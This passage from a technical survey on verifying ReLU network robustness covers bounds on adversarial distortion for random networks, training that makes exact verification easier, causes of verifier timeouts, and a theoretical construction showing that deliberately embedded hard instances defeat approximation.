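H(y) = −2.75 + 2(y_1 + y_2 + y_3) − 3(max(0, y_1) + max(0, y_2) + max(0, y_3)).

Raising an input lowers the output at rate 1, and lowering an input lowers it at rate 2. The origin is therefore a local maximum, and an attack that only moves uphill never leaves it. In other instances, the sets may be large enough to create an uphill direction. We can remove it by changing the coefficient of the fractional penalty from d to max(d, n + 1). Since no set has more than n elements, the penalty then outweighs any gain from raising an input, and the proof still works unchanged.

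### How closely r0 is known for random networks

The attacks give upper bounds on r0. For lower bounds we need the Lipschitz constant K, which Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determined up to a constant factor for wide random ReLU networks without added constants. With L hidden layers and high probability, K is of order

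- √(d ln(eL)) in ℓp for p from 1 up to 2,
- d^(1−1/p) √(ln(eL)) in ℓp for p of 2 or more, including ℓ∞.

Depth has little effect here. The factor √(ln(eL)) is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred. The sharp estimate needs hidden layers at least about dL⁶ ln(eL) units wide.

Dirksen and colleagues don't discuss r0, but combining their estimate with the near-linearity that Bartlett and colleagues proved bounds it above and below. Let ‖x‖ be the Euclidean length of x. In Dirksen and colleagues' scaling, the last hidden layer's output has length at least ‖x‖/2 with high probability, and the final weights are standard normal, so |F(x)| is at least ‖x‖/16 about nine times in ten. Dividing by K gives the lower bound on r0.

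For the upper bound, we use the fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest attacks, which moves every input by the same amount s in whichever direction pushes F(x) toward zero. This changes a linear function by s times the sum of its absolute slopes, and that sum is of order d here, by another estimate of Dirksen and colleagues. Since F(x) is of order ‖x‖, an s of order ‖x‖/d is enough. The ℓ2 length of this step is of order ‖x‖/√d, well within the region where Bartlett and colleagues showed that the gradient barely changes, so the linear calculation is accurate.

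For a fixed depth, leaving out factors that depend only on the depth, the results are:

| Norm | Lower bound on r0 | Upper bound on r0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ‖x‖/√d | ‖x‖/√d | Constant |
| ℓ∞ | ‖x‖/d | ‖x‖/d | Constant |
| ℓ1 | ‖x‖/√d | ‖x‖ | √d |

In every ℓp norm from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, r0 is therefore known to within a factor that does not grow with the number of inputs. This factor may not be small, since the constant in the upper bound grows exponentially with depth and none of the papers gives numerical values for all the constants.

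The upper and lower bounds are far apart in ℓ1, the norm used in Theorem 3.1. Their ratio, before constants, is √d, which is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10. At least part of this gap comes from a weak lower bound, because K reflects the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and the ℓ1 slope near x is much smaller. The gap is therefore not evidence that random networks are hard in ℓ1.

The upper bounds in the table do not apply to very deep random networks. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the depth grows as a power of the number of inputs, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, so there is no small adversarial change to find.

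A bracket that holds for most random networks is also weaker than a certified lower bound. It correctly predicts r0 for a newly drawn network with high probability, but it guarantees nothing about a particular network, which might be one of the rare exceptions. Checking K directly doesn't solve this, because computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is also NP-hard.

The results also do not automatically carry over to trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. At least some networks trained to resist attacks do not stay nearly linear. Bubeck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such networks withstood one-step attacks but not multi-step ones.

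### Training that makes verification easier

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that each undecided ReLU that becomes fixed halves the number of cases an exact verifier must search in the worst case. In H, all the units are undecided once the ℓ1 radius exceeds 1. The d units max(0, y_j − 1/2) make H hard. If they were fixed over the region of interest, one linear program would find the nearest adversarial point in that region.

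Training can be designed to fix units. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) trained small ReLU networks to imitate standard test functions of two variables, then found each network's exact minimum with an integer-programming solver. This minimization uses the same encoding as exact verification but searches the whole input range instead of a small ball around one image. During training, Tsay computed a range for each ReLU's input and penalized wide ranges.

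Without the penalty, the solver consistently exceeded its 30-minute limit on networks with five hidden layers of 25 units. For networks with three hidden layers, a moderate penalty reduced the number of undecided units from 75 to between 32 and 43 on the two simpler functions. The drop from 75 to 43 divides the worst-case number of cases by 2^32, or about four billion. The actual speedup was smaller because solvers never visit most of those cases. Still, across all the penalties Tsay tried, solving times fell by up to four orders of magnitude. On the two simpler functions, most solves with the moderate penalty took less than a second.

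The loss of accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty. This table gives the test error as a multiple of the error without a penalty, averaged over three functions.

| Penalty strength | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 (moderate) | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 3.15 | 4.77 | 11.04 |

A weak penalty even lowered the error, though Tsay does not claim that this holds in general. Ordinary penalties on weight size also made solving easier in some cases, but they reduced accuracy far more at the same nominal strengths. Another penalty targeted the gap between the integer program and its linear relaxation. It nearly closed the gap but left the number of undecided units unchanged, so the solver still had to branch.

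These networks are much smaller than image classifiers, and they predict a number instead of a class. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether one proof can serve many verification questions for classifiers. It compares six training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including standard training, training against attacks and training for certification, using networks with seven layers of 200 units. For 100 images per network, the study allowed different random sets of pixels to change and recorded which ReLUs stayed fixed across all these sets. The results differed substantially between training methods.

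Bournez and colleagues point out that limiting a network's width cannot by itself make verification tractable, because verification is already hard for their networks of width 4.

### What makes verifiers time out

Troxell and colleagues measured what slows verifiers on both hand-built and trained networks. They built 225 instances that they could prove robust, so that every timeout would mean a verifier had failed to find a proof that exists. One family has the same shape as the set-cover network, a minimum of maxima. Each maximum is over a pair of ReLUs with inputs w·x + b_1 and −w·x + b_2. If b_1 + b_2 is positive, at least one input in each pair is positive, so every maximum is positive and so is the minimum.

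The proof takes two lines, but verifiers that treat the ReLUs separately can miss it. With a limit of ten minutes per instance, PyRAT solved all 14 instances in this family, α,β-CROWN solved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. The fifth verifier could not process these networks. So a verifier can time out because of its method, even when the instance has a short proof.

Across all the hand-built families, α,β-CROWN solved 193 of 225 instances, or 86%. On two older benchmarks of trained image classifiers, it solved 56 of 120, or 47%. The comparison is rough because the time limit for the trained networks was only six minutes, but it shows that networks designed to be difficult are not always harder for verifiers than trained ones.

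For each instance, Troxell and colleagues recorded five quantities:

- the smallest margin found by sampling,
- the looseness of simple interval bounds,
- the fraction of undecided units,
- the variety of gradients at the sampled points,
- the effective number of inputs to which the margin is sensitive.

At each sampled point, the last quantity is the square of the sum of the absolute slopes, divided by the sum of the squared slopes. It is 1 if only one input matters and d if all inputs matter equally.

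In one of the trained benchmarks, the last 16 instances, unlike the others, had extremely loose interval bounds. In the other benchmark, several instances that at most two verifiers could certify had an effective number of inputs above 1,000. When the effective number of inputs was small, the fraction of undecided units had little effect on the timeout rate.

A random network's slopes at a point are approximately independent and normally distributed, so its effective number of inputs is about 2d/π, or roughly 500 for MNIST and 1,960 for CIFAR-10. The effective number for the max–min set-cover network is at most 1 at almost every point, because the output there equals a single t_j and depends on at most one input. By this measure, the trained networks that were hard to verify are much closer to random networks than to set-cover networks.

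Trained networks could still contain a hard set system. The five quantities predict how much difficulty current verifiers will have, but they don't measure whether a network contains a hidden combinatorial problem. A set-cover network could score well on these quantities and still have a minimum distortion that is hard to approximate.

### Typical networks and deliberately hard ones

Assuming P ≠ NP, some ReLU networks are provably hard, but there is no proof that typical trained networks are, and Soltanalian explicitly declines to claim it. The evidence on trained networks is mixed. Verifiers decide most competition instances but time out on many image classifiers, and a timeout may reflect only the verifier's method, as the hand-built instances show. A proof would need a precise definition of "typical" that covers networks of unlimited size, and ordinary training on a fixed dataset does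 not supply one.

The claim that a trained network can contain a hard part has a simple proof if someone adds the part on purpose. The following version is new here. Let G be any trained network with G(x) < 0, and give it extra inputs z that are 1/2 for every example in the data. Let g be the 3-SAT network for a formula with m clauses, and let

F(x, z) = G(x) + M max(0, g(z̄) − m/3 + 1/6),

where z̄ is 1/2 + R(z − 1/2), clamped between 0 and 1. At z = 1/2 the added term is 0, so F agrees with G on every example and has the same accuracy. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the added term is 0 everywhere and r0 is exactly what it was for G. If the formula is satisfiable and M is larger than 6|G(x)|, moving the extra inputs by 1/(2R) flips the decision. Since R can be as large as we like, no fast algorithm can approximate r0 for these networks within any fixed factor unless P = NP, even if it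 knows r0 for G.

Anyone who inspected this network would see the extra inputs. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can hide adversarial points in a network so that no efficient test distinguishes it from an honestly trained one.

The difference matters to anyone who uses a network from a supplier they don't trust. Good results on typical networks are weak evidence about a network that its supplier has deliberately made hard to verify. Adding a little random noise to the weights doesn't solve this in general, because Soltanalian's theorem shows that exact verification remains hard in the worst case. However, a correct verifier never certifies an unsafe network. If a supplier makes it time out, the user can refuse the network or ask for one trained to be easy to verify. This protection depends on correct software. Troxell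 and colleagues found a bug that made one popular verifier declare non-robust networks robust, and its developers have since fixed it.

The construction above depends on a person writing the formula into the weights. Neither the construction nor the theorems and measurements in this section give evidence that training on ordinary data would also produce hard parts.
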